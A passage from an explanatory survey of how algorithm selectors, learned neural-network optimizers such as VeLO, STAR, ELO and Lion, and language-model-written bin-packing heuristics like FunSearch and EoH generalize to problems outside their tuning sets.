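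The winner, ASAP.v2, had also been lucky. It scored 0.025 on one set of constraint problems, but when Lindauer and colleagues reran it with 1,500 random seeds, it did that well less than 0.5% of the time. With its median score on that set, it would have finished third overall. The 2017 competition used a single split of the data, which left more room for luck than the 2015 competition's average over ten splits.

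Chance can inflate the virtual best solver as well. In 2015, most entries did no better than the single best solver on a set of random SAT formulas, even though the virtual best solver appeared to be 12 times faster. Many of the solvers make random choices, and the data contained only one run of each per formula. The virtual best solver's results therefore included lucky runs, which no selector can predict. The organizers planned to drop the set.

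Lindauer and colleagues concluded that a good selector is still much better than the single best solver. But no entry was best on every kind of problem, and choosing the best entry for each problem set would have reduced the remaining gap in 2017 from 38% to 29%. They also recommended testing selectors with several seeds or several test sets.

### Selectors for black-box optimization

In these competitions, the training and test instances came from the same sets of problems. Research on black-box optimization has tested selectors on problems from sets they weren't trained on. A black-box optimizer looks for the lowest point of a function without knowing its formula, using only the values at the points it tries. Selectors for this task sample some points and compute features such as how rugged the function appears to be.

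Early results were good. The selector in *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (Kerschke and Trautmann, 2017) had half the average relative running time of the single best solver. Like much of the field, Kerschke and Trautmann worked with BBOB, a standard suite of 24 functions that researchers can shift or transform to make many instances of each.

These near-copies make it easy to overestimate a selector. In *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, Petelin and Cenikj (2025) trained models to rank five optimizers on 15 instances of each of the 24 BBOB functions, and measured how often a model put a pair of optimizers in the wrong order. When other instances of the same functions were in the training set, a model with standard features was wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 30% for a baseline that always gave the same ranking. But a model given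 only the function's label, which is useless for a new function, was wrong 5% of the time. When Petelin and Cenikj held out whole functions, both models did about as well as the baseline. *A Survey of Features Used for Representing Black-box Single-objective Continuous Optimization* (2024) reports that the easier test, on new instances of the training functions, is the most common one for selectors on BBOB.

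Selectors have had even more trouble moving to a different suite. In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) trained selectors to choose among eight optimizers, using each of four suites in turn, and tested them on all four: BBOB, a second academic suite called CEC, 400 robot-motion problems and 400 drone-path problems. The baseline was the optimizer with the best average on the training suite. On problems with six variables, most selectors did not beat it on a new suite. Training on CEC and testing on drone paths was an exception, raising the score by up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the gain fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 when the researchers rescaled the data before computing features. On problems with 24 or 30 variables, selectors trained on robot problems beat the baseline by 0.1 to 0.2.

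The selectors failed partly because many of them nearly always chose the same optimizer. On six-variable problems, those trained on BBOB did so 90% of the time, and those trained on drone paths did so 96%. The features are also part of the problem, and more training data of the same kind would not fix that. In an earlier study that Cenikj and colleagues cite, the optimizers performed differently on some functions that had similar features.

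Comparing the features of two benchmark suites can give some warning that a model trained on one will predict performance poorly on the other. In *Generalization Ability of Feature-based Performance Prediction Models*, Nikolikj, Kostovska and colleagues (2024) used a statistical test to compare the features of BBOB and three editions of CEC. BBOB differed significantly from all three, and models trained on it made larger errors on the CEC suites for two of the three optimizers. The 2014 and 2015 editions of CEC did not differ significantly from each other, and models trained on the 2014 edition made smaller errors on the 2015 one. But the CEC suites had only 15 to 30 functions each, too few for the test to detect small differences reliably.

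### Whether more training instances can make up for the wrong ones

In *Impact of Training Instance Selection on Automated Algorithm Selection Models*, Dietrich, Vermetten and colleagues (2024) blended BBOB functions into 11,800 new ones. They trained selectors to choose among seven optimizers, using the original BBOB functions, random samples of the full collection, or samples chosen to be as varied as possible. With 120 training instances of two-variable functions, every selector closed the whole gap between the single best and virtual best solvers on its own training set. Those trained on the original BBOB functions did not beat the single best solver on any of the other sets, so their transfer ratio was zero or less.

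Random samples produced selectors that generalized better to the rest of the collection than varied samples did, because random samples had the same mix of functions as the test set. Even 24 random instances closed 4% of the gap on average, while varied samples needed at least 120 to close any of it. The sample sizes tested were 24, 120, 600, 1,200, 1,800 and 3,600, and varied samples matched random ones when they were one size larger. Because of the mismatch with the test set, varied samples therefore needed between 1.5 and 5 times as many instances.

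This probably makes the problem look easier than it is. Both kinds of sample came from the same collection, and the varied samples became more like the random ones as they grew. With 24 instances, the average distance between functions was 6.81 in varied samples and 4.22 in random ones, but with 3,600 instances it was 4.60 and 4.53. So the larger samples helped partly by removing the mismatch between the two kinds.

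Cenikj and colleagues had more success when they trained the selectors on all four of their suites combined, and every selector beat the baseline. But the test problems came from the same four suites, so the result shows that including the target problems in training helps. It doesn't show whether a varied training set helps with a kind of problem it doesn't contain.

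## Learned and machine-discovered training algorithms

Unfamiliar problems are even harder for programs that learn how to train neural networks than they were for selectors. People want to use these programs on large networks that take days or weeks to train, but it is usually practical to tune them only on small networks and short runs.

A neural network's behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them step by step. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its error (the loss), and computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. An optimizer then turns the gradient into a change in the weights. The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, a popular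 alternative, also keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to scale the step for each weight. AdamW and NAdamW are refinements of Adam.

Researchers designed these rules by hand. A learned optimizer replaces them with a small neural network that takes in the gradient and related statistics and outputs a change to the weights of the model being trained. The optimizer's own weights come from a search that tests it on many short training runs.

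### The inner and outer loops

Write $\phi_t$ for the weights of the network in training after $t$ steps, $\ell_i$ for its loss on training task $i$, and $\theta$ for the weights of the learned optimizer $U$. The inner loop trains the network:

$$\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-U\big(\nabla\ell_i(\phi_t),\ldots;\theta\big),\qquad t=0,\ldots,T-1$$

The dots stand for other inputs, such as running averages of past gradients. If $U$ just multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, this is the simplest hand-designed optimizer.

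The outer loop looks for values of $\theta$ that make the inner loop work well. One instance is now a whole training run, and its cost $c(\theta,i)$ is usually either the final loss or the average loss over the run. With the final loss, the outer loop minimizes

$$\hat J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\big(\phi^{(i)}_T(\theta)\big)$$

which is the same average over a tuning set that SMAC minimizes when it tunes a SAT solver.

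The outer loop could compute how the final loss depends on $\theta$ by working backwards through every step of the run, but over long runs the resulting gradients tend to explode or vanish. Many teams use evolution strategies instead. They draw a small random change $\epsilon$, train the same network once with $\theta+\epsilon$ and once with $\theta-\epsilon$, and move $\theta$ toward the version that did better:

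$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma^2}\big[c(\theta+\epsilon,i)-c(\theta-\epsilon,i)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random change. In practice they average this over many changes and tasks.

If the outer loop uses complete training runs, each outer step takes at least two of them, and the loop may need many thousands of steps. Tuning runs are therefore short and the networks small, so using the optimizer for real work nearly always involves a distribution shift. The new run may be longer, the network larger, or the task of a different kind.

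### Failure on longer runs

Run length was an early problem for learned optimizers. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues published an influential one, which the outer loop had trained on 100-step runs of a tiny network that recognizes handwritten digits. The optimizer also worked on a network with twice as many units and in runs of 200 steps, but in much longer runs the loss rose dramatically. It also did poorly when the network's units used a different activation function, the formula that turns a unit's input into its output. Lv, Jiang and Li (2017) set out to fix these weaknesses in *Learning Gradient Descent*.

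Lv and colleagues explain one cause with a simple example. Suppose the loss is $\lambda\phi^2$, with gradient $2\lambda\phi$. Subtracting $1/(2\lambda)$ times the gradient from $\phi$ reaches the minimum in one step. If every tuning run has $\lambda=1$, the outer loop can learn to subtract half the gradient, which is perfect for those runs. On a new problem with $\lambda=4$, the same rule turns $\phi$ into $-3\phi$, so each step triples the distance from the minimum.

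To remedy this, they rescaled each weight of the training problem by a random factor, from about 1/20 to 20, so that no fixed step size would work every time. They also gave the optimizer gradients scaled relative to their recent size, as Adam does. They still trained the optimizer on 100-step runs, but it could then train networks for several thousand. On the network used for tuning, the loss was still falling after 10,000 steps, although some hand-designed optimizers did slightly better.

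*Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) changed both the optimizer and its tuning set. In its optimizer, a very small network handled each weight, a larger one coordinated the weights in each layer, and a third coordinated the layers. This kept the overhead per weight low while letting weights share information. Each run began with a random step size, which the optimizer could raise or lower but not set directly, so memorizing one good value did not help.

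The tuning set contained small mathematical problems chosen for their variety, such as smooth bowls, curved valleys and functions with noisy or mostly zero gradients, but no neural networks. Run lengths varied widely, with occasional very long runs. The optimizer still matched tuned versions of Adam and other standard methods on four small problems outside the tuning set. It also trained two large image-recognition networks about as well as tuned optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, but then stopped making progress. The variety of the tuning set had increased the number of steps over which the optimizer was useful by a large factor, but not enough for full training runs.

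### Overfitting to the tuning tasks

In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues increased the tuning set to about 6,000 tasks, most of them small neural networks. Optimizers from outer training on smaller random subsets did poorly on held-out tasks, and losses became lower and more consistent as the number of training tasks grew.

They also compared the full optimizer with hand-designed ones on 100 tuning tasks and 100 held-out tasks from the same distribution. The table gives the average loss (lower is better), rescaled so that tasks are comparable.

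| Optimizer | Tuning tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer, one run | 0.077 | 0.113 |
| Adam, one learning rate for all tasks | 0.227 | 0.262 |
| Best of 10 ready-made settings for each task | 0.083 | 0.086 |

The learned optimizer beat Adam with a single learning rate by 0.149 on the tuning tasks and 0.148 on the held-out ones, a transfer ratio of 0.99. It was slightly ahead of the best of ten Adam settings on the tuning tasks but behind it on the held-out ones. Its median loss on the held-out tasks was still lower, 0.029 against 0.039, so a minority of bad results probably raised its average.

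Overfitting is easier to see when the tuning set is as small as possible. *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimizer whose outer loop used a single task, training a small network to classify pictures of clothing. During the search, the researchers also tested the optimizer on a different network that classified photographs. At first, it improved on both tasks and beat the best hand-designed optimizers on each. As the search went on, it kept improving on the clothing task but got worse on the photographs. This happened with both random seeds shown, even though the optimizer had only 197 weights.

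Metz and colleagues also checked whether a hand-designed optimizer could overfit in the same way. They tried random settings of NAdamW's eight searchable parameters, picked the settings that did best on the clothing task, and tested those on four other tasks. As they tried more settings, results started to get worse on two of the other tasks but kept improving on the remaining two, including the photographs. A learned optimizer is more flexible than NAdamW and may overfit more, but the cause in both cases is a long search on one task.

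Stopping the outer loop earlier would have given a better general-purpose optimizer here, but only results on a second task could have shown when to stop.

### Stability by design

Overfitting to a few tasks does not fully explain why learned optimizers break down in long runs. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, analyzed the problem using the mathematics of dynamical systems. In the simplest case, there is one weight, the loss is $\tfrac12 h\phi^2$, and the optimizer multiplies the gradient by a learned number $p$. Each step then gives

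$$\phi_{t+1}=(1-ph)\,\phi_t$$

The weight approaches the minimum only if the factor $1-ph$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Suppose the outer loop produces a slightly negative $p$ that makes the factor 1.01. After 100 steps, the distance from the minimum has grown by a factor of 2.7, which is easy to miss in a system with thousands of weights. After 10,000 steps, it has grown by a factor of about $10^{43}$. A fault that ruins long runs is therefore hard to detect in short tuning runs.

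Harrison and colleagues made three changes to keep the factor in the safe range:

1. They added the step of an ordinary optimizer to the learned one. With an ordinary learning rate $\alpha$, the factor becomes $1-(\alpha+p)h$, and training stays stable for any $p$ between $-\alpha$ and $2/h-\alpha$. A small error in the wrong direction is then harmless.
2. They pulled the learned optimizer's own weights strongly toward zero during outer training, so the ordinary step dominates unless the learned part really helps.
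3. They divided the output by a running estimate of the gradient's size, as Adam does, which makes stability depend less on the problem.

The resulting optimizer, STAR, was trained on a single small network but could train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with 175 times as many weights and for five times as many steps. STAR was stable, but it was not fast on all kinds of tasks. When the developers of a later optimizer, VeLO, ran STAR on their own collection of 109 tasks, tuned conventional optimizers needed 39% as many steps as STAR to reach the same loss on the median task.

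### VeLO and its limits

VeLO was an attempt to solve the problem through scale. Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months for its outer training, where a TPU-month is one month of work by one of Google's AI chips. The tasks included image classifiers, language models, networks that compress data, and other learned optimizers. The researchers varied these tasks with random modifications, such as lower numerical precision or delayed gradients, and sampled fast tasks more often than slow ones to save computing time. The user has to tell VeLO how many steps a run will take, and VeLO uses this number to lower the loss sharply near the end.

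VeLO beat learning-rate-tuned Adam on each of 83 test tasks that resembled the tuning tasks. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to match VeLO on about half of the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 NAdamW settings on more than 85% of the tasks, with no tuning of its own.

These test tasks were not strictly held out. The team built up the collection during the project, monitored part of it during outer training, and intervened when the results looked bad. After 17 days on the smallest problems, for example, they noticed signs of overfitting in the evaluations and switched to larger problems. A handful of such decisions can't explain a fourfold speedup, but results on less familiar tasks are better evidence of how far VeLO generalizes.

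The learned optimizer VeLO did well on several kinds of network that its tuning set did not contain, including object detectors and networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, but it had trouble with long runs and large networks. At first, its tuning runs had at most 20,000 steps, and it performed poorly on longer ones. Raising the limit to 200,000 steps improved long runs dramatically, but VeLO's results relative to other optimizers still worsen as runs approach 200,000 steps, and worsen further beyond that. On a network that predicts the properties of materials, it was far more effective than a tuned conventional optimizer in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 or more, its results got worse even in absolute terms.

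VeLO also falls behind on networks with more than about 500 million weights. Only a few tasks in its tuning set used networks even 5% of that size. On a language model with 8 billion weights, training was unstable, and VeLO did worse than an untuned conventional optimizer. VeLO also works poorly when it takes over a partly trained network, because every tuning run started from random weights. In one test, the loss jumped as soon as VeLO replaced the previous optimizer.

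### An independent test of VeLO

Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. For each task, they measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target, set at the level the best optimizer typically reached after 75% of the allowed time. In the table, a score of 1 means an optimizer was the fastest on all four tasks, and 0 means it reached no target in time. Training targets use the examples the network learns from, and validation targets use new examples.

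| Optimizer | Training targets | Validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Two versions of gradient descent with momentum | 0.00 | 0.00 |

VeLO was clearly worse than Adam at reducing the training loss, which is what its outer loop had optimized. The rule for setting targets put VeLO at some disadvantage, because it makes much of its progress near the end of a run. Setting it for a shorter run should have corrected for this, but it still reached only one of the four training targets. The number of steps it was set for also strongly affected its results on single tasks. With the full number, VeLO met the target on a task about molecules and missed the one on predicting ad clicks, and with 75% the results were reversed. Rezk and colleagues conclude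 that users have to tune the number of steps, contrary to the claim that VeLO has no settings to tune.

VeLO did best on validation targets. Rezk and colleagues think this may be partly accidental. On several of the tasks, fitting the training examples too closely hurts validation results, and VeLO completes fewer steps in the time allowed because each step takes longer. Still, VeLO would have been a good choice on these tasks for someone who wanted a good model within a fixed time budget. Four tasks are too few to settle the matter. The original study found that VeLO did worst on this benchmark's molecule task, but in the re-test it reached the lowest training loss of any optimizer on that task.

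Part of the disagreement comes from distribution shift. Most of the evidence for VeLO's large speedups came from tasks similar to its tuning tasks, and the MLCommons tasks are much larger. The shift also matters economically, because the 4,000 TPU-months spent training VeLO are worthwhile only if it saves time on tasks that nobody has yet solved.

### ELO: more practice on the later steps

A newer method, ELO, gets good results with a tiny fraction of VeLO's computing budget. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) observe that outer training wastes effort by starting every run from random weights. The optimizer soon learns to handle the early steps but keeps training on them, and it gets little training on the later steps, where failures occur.

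The first is a saved starting point. After each stretch of training, ELO stores the state of the run at the step with the lowest loss, just before progress stopped or the loss began to rise. The next stretch continues from that state with 80% probability. On its own, this made outer training unstable because it exposed the optimizer to hard situations before it could handle easy ones.

The second part is a teacher. Early in outer training, a hand-designed optimizer controls the inner run, and the learned one earns a good score by matching the direction and size of its steps. The score is

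$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{imitation}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{task}}$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 during outer training. By the end, only the task loss counts, so the learned optimizer can improve on its teacher.

Huang and colleagues applied ELO to two existing designs, using four sets of tiny images and a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. Outer training took less than seven hours on one modern GPU. They then used each design, with and without ELO, to train a vision transformer on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The 197-weight design from the 2022 study had transferred badly, and ELO raised its accuracy from 32.1% to 75.2%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. Celo2, a newer design that already transferred well, improved from 75.9% to 76.4%.

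Celo2 with ELO beat both AdamW and Muon, a strong hand-designed optimizer, on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon won on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Size is a likely reason, since Huang and colleagues say their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. But they also used the two smaller models to develop ELO. They compared teachers and scoring rules on the 30-million-weight model, and chose the 80% probability from three candidates on the 124-million-weight model. So few choices probably biased the results only slightly, but the 1.3-billion-weight model is the cleaner test. They also tuned the learning rate for each family of optimizers, so these learned optimizers still need tuning.

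### Learned optimizers that train learned optimizers

Outer training is itself a training run, normally with Adam as its optimizer. A learned optimizer could replace Adam and train its successor. If the successor were better, it could train the next one, which would be a simple form of recursive self-improvement.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues tried the first step of this in their 2020 study. They froze the weights of their finished learned optimizer and used it in the outer loop to train new learned optimizers from random starting weights. For comparison, they trained others with Adam at two learning rates, the one they had used to train the original optimizer and the best one they found for a run of this length. They measured progress by having each new optimizer train 100 networks.

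For 10,000 outer steps, the new optimizers improved about as fast as those trained with Adam. This success was surprising because training an optimizer was unlike any of the roughly 6,000 tuning tasks. Its gradients, for instance, are much noisier because they come from comparisons between whole training runs. Metz and colleagues compare the result to the point at which a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer, can first compile itself.

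The new optimizers got worse after 10,000 steps, which was also the length of the inner runs in the original optimizer's own outer training, so this looks like the failure on long runs that affected learned optimizers from the start. The experiment also relied on a human choice. The learned optimizer made no progress until the researchers limited every gradient value to between $-0.1$ and 0.1, a precaution they copied from their setup for Adam.

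The experiment showed that a learned optimizer can replace Adam for a while, but not that each generation improves on the last. The learned optimizer performed about as well as Adam in the outer loop, so there was no speedup to carry into the next generation, and the researchers did not report using the new optimizers to train a third. The researchers also had to supply the tasks, the scoring and the design of the new optimizers.

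Two years later, the VeLO team repeated the attempt with a much stronger optimizer. On small versions of the problem, VeLO matched or beat Adam in most cases where the new optimizer had to learn only one task, but it diverged in one case. When VeLO trained a new optimizer with its own design on a few small tasks, training was unstable until the researchers averaged the gradients over four times as many runs. Even then, VeLO did worse than a well-tuned Adam.

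Metz and colleagues then used VeLO to repeat its own outer training on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but training soon diverged. VeLO did better at training the simpler design from 2020, which kept improving over a three-day run, but VeLO did not overtake tuned Adam. They concluded that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". VeLO's large gains on ordinary networks had not made it better at training learned optimizers, the one task that would have let the gains compound, even though its tuning set included some.

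### Lion: searching for a rule in code

The outer loop can also search for a short program, which people can read and simplify. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used an evolutionary search that started from AdamW and made random changes to its code, long before AI agents began to edit training code themselves. They named the optimizer it led to Lion. With $g_t$ for the gradient and $m_t$ for a running average of past gradients, its rule is

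$$\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-\eta\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1m_t+(1-\beta_1)g_t\big)+\lambda\phi_t\big]$$

$$m_{t+1}=\beta_2m_t+(1-\beta_2)g_t$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so apart from the small shrinkage term $\lambda\phi_t$, every weight moves by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than Adam because it stores one running average instead of two.

The search that produced Lion scored programs on small proxy tasks that took less than 20 minutes on one chip, while the intended tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. The search clearly overfit to the proxy tasks. In each run, the best proxy score kept rising, but at some point the top-scoring programs began to do worse on larger validation tasks. Runs in which this happened later tended to produce programs that generalized better.

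They dealt with this by testing promising programs on a series of increasingly large tasks and dropping those that failed to beat the baseline. They also removed lines of code that made little difference. The large tests took too much compute to use inside the search, but they could be run on the few programs that survived. This is a practical compromise for any search that uses low-compute proxies, although the larger tasks are no longer held out once they are used to select programs.

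Lion's gains carried over to large vision models. It improved the accuracy of vision transformers on ImageNet by up to 2 percentage points and cut pre-training compute on a larger image collection by up to a factor of five. On language models, its developers reported results similar to or better than Adam's.

The later paper *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tuned ten optimizers separately on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and found that Lion performed about as well as AdamW. Lion needed quite different settings, so copying AdamW's would have made it look worse. Many hand-designed optimizers also fell short of their published speedups, often because the original studies had not tuned AdamW well enough. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, had a 1.4-fold speedup over AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1-fold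 on the largest. Even a hand-designed optimizer's advantage can therefore shrink as models grow, and a poorly tuned baseline can exaggerate that advantage.

### DiscoRL: the effect of more varied environments

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a game-playing program, by rewarding its actions. The learning rule determines what the agent should predict and how it should change its behavior in response to what happens. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues had a neural network learn this rule from the experience of many agents in many environments. They call the result DiscoRL.

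The search used 57 Atari video games to produce the version of the rule called Disco57. On those same games, new agents that learned with Disco57 outscored agents using any published hand-designed rule. Disco57 also beat the published methods on ProcGen, which is stronger evidence because the search did not use any of ProcGen's 16 games.

Transfer depended on both the number and the kind of training environments. Rules discovered with more Atari games did better on ProcGen. A rule discovered on 57 simple grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares to collect objects, did much worse on Atari than a rule discovered on the same number of Atari games, so the difference must come from what the environments contained.

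A second version, Disco103, added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional environments to the 57 games. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better elsewhere. Its ProcGen scores don't count as transfer, because those games were now in the tuning set. But it also did better than Disco57 on Crafter, a survival game in neither version's tuning set, and reached human-level performance.

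## Heuristics written by language models

The search that produced Lion edited code at random. Since 2023, several groups have had language models write the candidate programs instead. Most of these programs are heuristics, quick rules that find good but not always optimal solutions to hard problems. Scoring a heuristic takes seconds or minutes, so researchers have tested the results on thousands of unfamiliar instances.

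### FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a forerunner of its AlphaEvolve system, made the approach widely known. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe how it works. The user supplies a scoring program and a skeleton for solving the problem, with one key function left open. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

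1. Pick two earlier versions of the function, favoring high scores and short code.
2. Put them in a prompt, the better one last, and have the language model write the next version.
3. Run the skeleton with the new function on a set of sample instances and combine the scores, for example by averaging them.
4. Store the function and its score, unless it crashed, ran too long or gave invalid output.

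To keep the functions varied, FunSearch divides them into groups that evolve separately. It periodically clears out the worst half of the groups and restarts each with a top function from a surviving group. The language model's weights never change. FunSearch generated about a million functions to produce the published results.

This loop cannot overfit on some problems. FunSearch also searched for cap sets, which are collections of grid points with no three in a line, and found one with 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before. The cap set itself was the goal, so, unlike a heuristic, it did not have to work on instances that the search never saw.

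*Evolution of Heuristics* (EoH; Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) needs far fewer candidates, and a run of 20 rounds took about 2,000 queries to GPT-3.5. The model describes each heuristic in plain language before writing the code. Two of the five prompts ask for a new heuristic, either as different as possible from its parents or based on an idea they share. The other three ask the model to modify a heuristic, adjust its numbers or simplify it. EoH keeps the 20 best candidates after each round.

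### What a bin-packing heuristic computes

Both teams tested their systems on online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and the program must permanently place each in a bin of fixed capacity before it sees the next. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The usual measure is excess bins, the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound, such as the total size of the items divided by the capacity. Best Fit, a simple rule from the 1970s, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room.

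The language model writes only the function $f$ that scores the bins. In the simplest case, an item of size $s$ goes into bin

$$j^*=\arg\max_{j\,:\,b_j\ge s} f(s,b_j)$$

where $b_j$ is the space left in bin $j$. Best Fit is the function $f=s-b_j$.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what FunSearch's functions do. FunSearch tuned one of them on 20 instances of 120 items each, with sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100 and bins of capacity 150. If an item would leave a gap of 7 or less in some bin, the function picks roughly the tightest such bin. Otherwise, it picks the first bin in which the gap would exceed 21, opening a new bin if necessary.

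Suppose an item of size 60 arrives, and the only open bin has 70 left. Best Fit uses that bin and leaves a gap of 10, which no later item can fill because no item is smaller than 20. FunSearch's function opens a new bin and saves the 70 for an item that fits better. On average, FunSearch's function uses 2% fewer bins than Best Fit with 500 items, but it uses more with fewer than about 90, because too few well-fitting items arrive before the sequence ends.

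FunSearch tuned another function on five instances of 5,000 items, with sizes drawn from a hump-shaped Weibull distribution that produces few small items. This function's code is much harder to understand. One line subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find that this function, too, mostly avoids leaving gaps that are too small to fill.

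They then wrote this principle as a rule with two thresholds that they could tune within minutes on a laptop. The rule used 0.7% fewer bins than the first function and 0.1% fewer than the second, each on the distribution FunSearch had designed it for. Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that knowing Best Fit could be beaten may have helped them. Their analysis also suggests that the evolved functions should fail when small items are common or sequences are short.

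### Gains on familiar instances

Liu and colleagues compared Best Fit, FunSearch's Weibull function and EoH's best heuristic on new Weibull instances. The table shows excess bins in percent.

| Items | Bin capacity | Best Fit | FunSearch | EoH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (as in tuning) | 100 (as in tuning) | 4.08 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.09 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.87 | 3.78 | 2.24 |
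| 5,000 | 500 | 3.91 | 1.47 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4.50 | 6.75 | 2.13 |

EoH's gain held up on new instances similar to those in its tuning set. Its final tuning score corresponds to an excess of about 0.7%, close to the 0.80% on the new instances. Five tuning instances were probably enough because each contains 5,000 packing decisions, which average out much of the luck.

However, the tuning score, measured only on bins of capacity 100, was a poor guide to performance on other bin sizes. Two simplified versions of EoH produced heuristics with almost the same excess on instances of the tuning type, 0.99% and 0.97%. When the capacity rose to 500, still with 5,000 items, the first had an excess of 55.48% and the second 1.36%.

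### The benchmark study

Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) ran a much broader test in *Beyond the Hype*, comparing three FunSearch heuristics and two from the EoH project with five simple older rules on 6,064 instances from 12 datasets. They left out two standard datasets because FunSearch and EoH had used the same distributions for tuning or validation.

Best Fit came first overall, with an average excess of 5.85%, and was best or tied for best on ten of the 12 datasets. Evolved heuristics won on the other two, which resembled the instances those heuristics were tuned on. A FunSearch heuristic tuned on bins of capacity 150 won on a dataset with bin capacities of 100 to 150. A heuristic that a code-only version of EoH had tuned on Weibull instances won on a dataset with Weibull item sizes but different parameters.

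FunSearch's threshold function came second overall without winning any dataset outright, probably because of its design. In a bin of capacity 10,000, a gap of 21 is negligible, so the function nearly always picks the first bin with room, which is another of the simple older rules.

FunSearch's Weibull function came last on every dataset, including the one with Weibull sizes. Its average excess on the benchmark was 113%, about 20 times that of Best Fit, so it used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. However, Sim and colleagues measured an excess of 0.37% on instances of 10,000 items from the distribution the function was made for, compared with 4.00% for Best Fit.

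Some shifts increased the gains. The threshold function beat Best Fit by 0.5 percentage points on sequences as short as those used to tune it, and by 2.5 points on the longest sequences from the same distribution. The bins the function leaves partly empty at the end matter less in a long sequence.

Adjusting the numbers in the evolved code did not fix the failures. Sim and colleagues retuned four of the five heuristics on five instances each, and the average excess across the benchmark changed by at most 2.5% of its value. The threshold function got worse on its own distribution, where its excess on the longest sequences rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly above Best Fit's 4.94%. Five short instances may have been too few to tune ten thresholds.

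Many later systems still compete on Weibull instances. *GigaEvo* (2025) reports an excess of 0.55%, compared with 0.68% for FunSearch, and *TIDE* (2026) varies the capacity and the number of items but keeps the Weibull sizes. Herrmann and Pallez found no work on packing Weibull-distributed items online before FunSearch, so small improvements on these instances are little evidence of progress on bin packing in general.

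### EoH-S: ten heuristics that complement each other

EoH-S accepts that a single heuristic may not suit all instances and evolves a set of ten. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, score a set $H$ by its best member on each of the $n$ tuning instances:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_{h\in H}c(h,i_j)$$

After each round, EoH-S keeps the heuristic with the best average, then repeatedly adds the one that most improves the set's score. A heuristic that is poor on average survives if it is the best on a few instances. For some prompts, EoH-S also picks as parents the two heuristics whose scores differ most across instances.

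The tuning set had 128 Weibull instances with 200 to 2,000 items and bins of capacity 100. On this more varied set, ordinary EoH found a single heuristic that barely beat Best Fit even in tuning. On new instances with 10,000 items and a capacity of 200, the excess was 1.54% for Best Fit, 1.52% for the best of EoH's top ten heuristics on each instance, and 0.14% for the best of EoH-S's ten. For route planning, EoH-S tuned a set of heuristics on clustered cities. On 500 evenly scattered cities, the set's routes were 11.1% longer than a strong solver's, compared with 15.7% for the best rival set.

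These figures assume that the best heuristic is always chosen for each instance. For route planning, a user can run all ten heuristics and keep the shortest route, which takes ten times as much computation. Online bin packing allows no second attempt, so the user has to choose a heuristic before seeing the items, and EoH-S does not provide a way to choose. A learned selector would make mistakes and could itself overfit, as the theory of portfolio size predicts.

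Tuning also takes more computation, because each candidate runs on 128 instances instead of five, though the number of queries to the language model stays the same. The set covers only the kinds of variety in its tuning instances. On four of five standard bin-packing collections, it beat the best rival set by at most 0.2 percentage points. On the fifth, a small collection of hard instances, it cut the excess from 13.8% to 9.5%.

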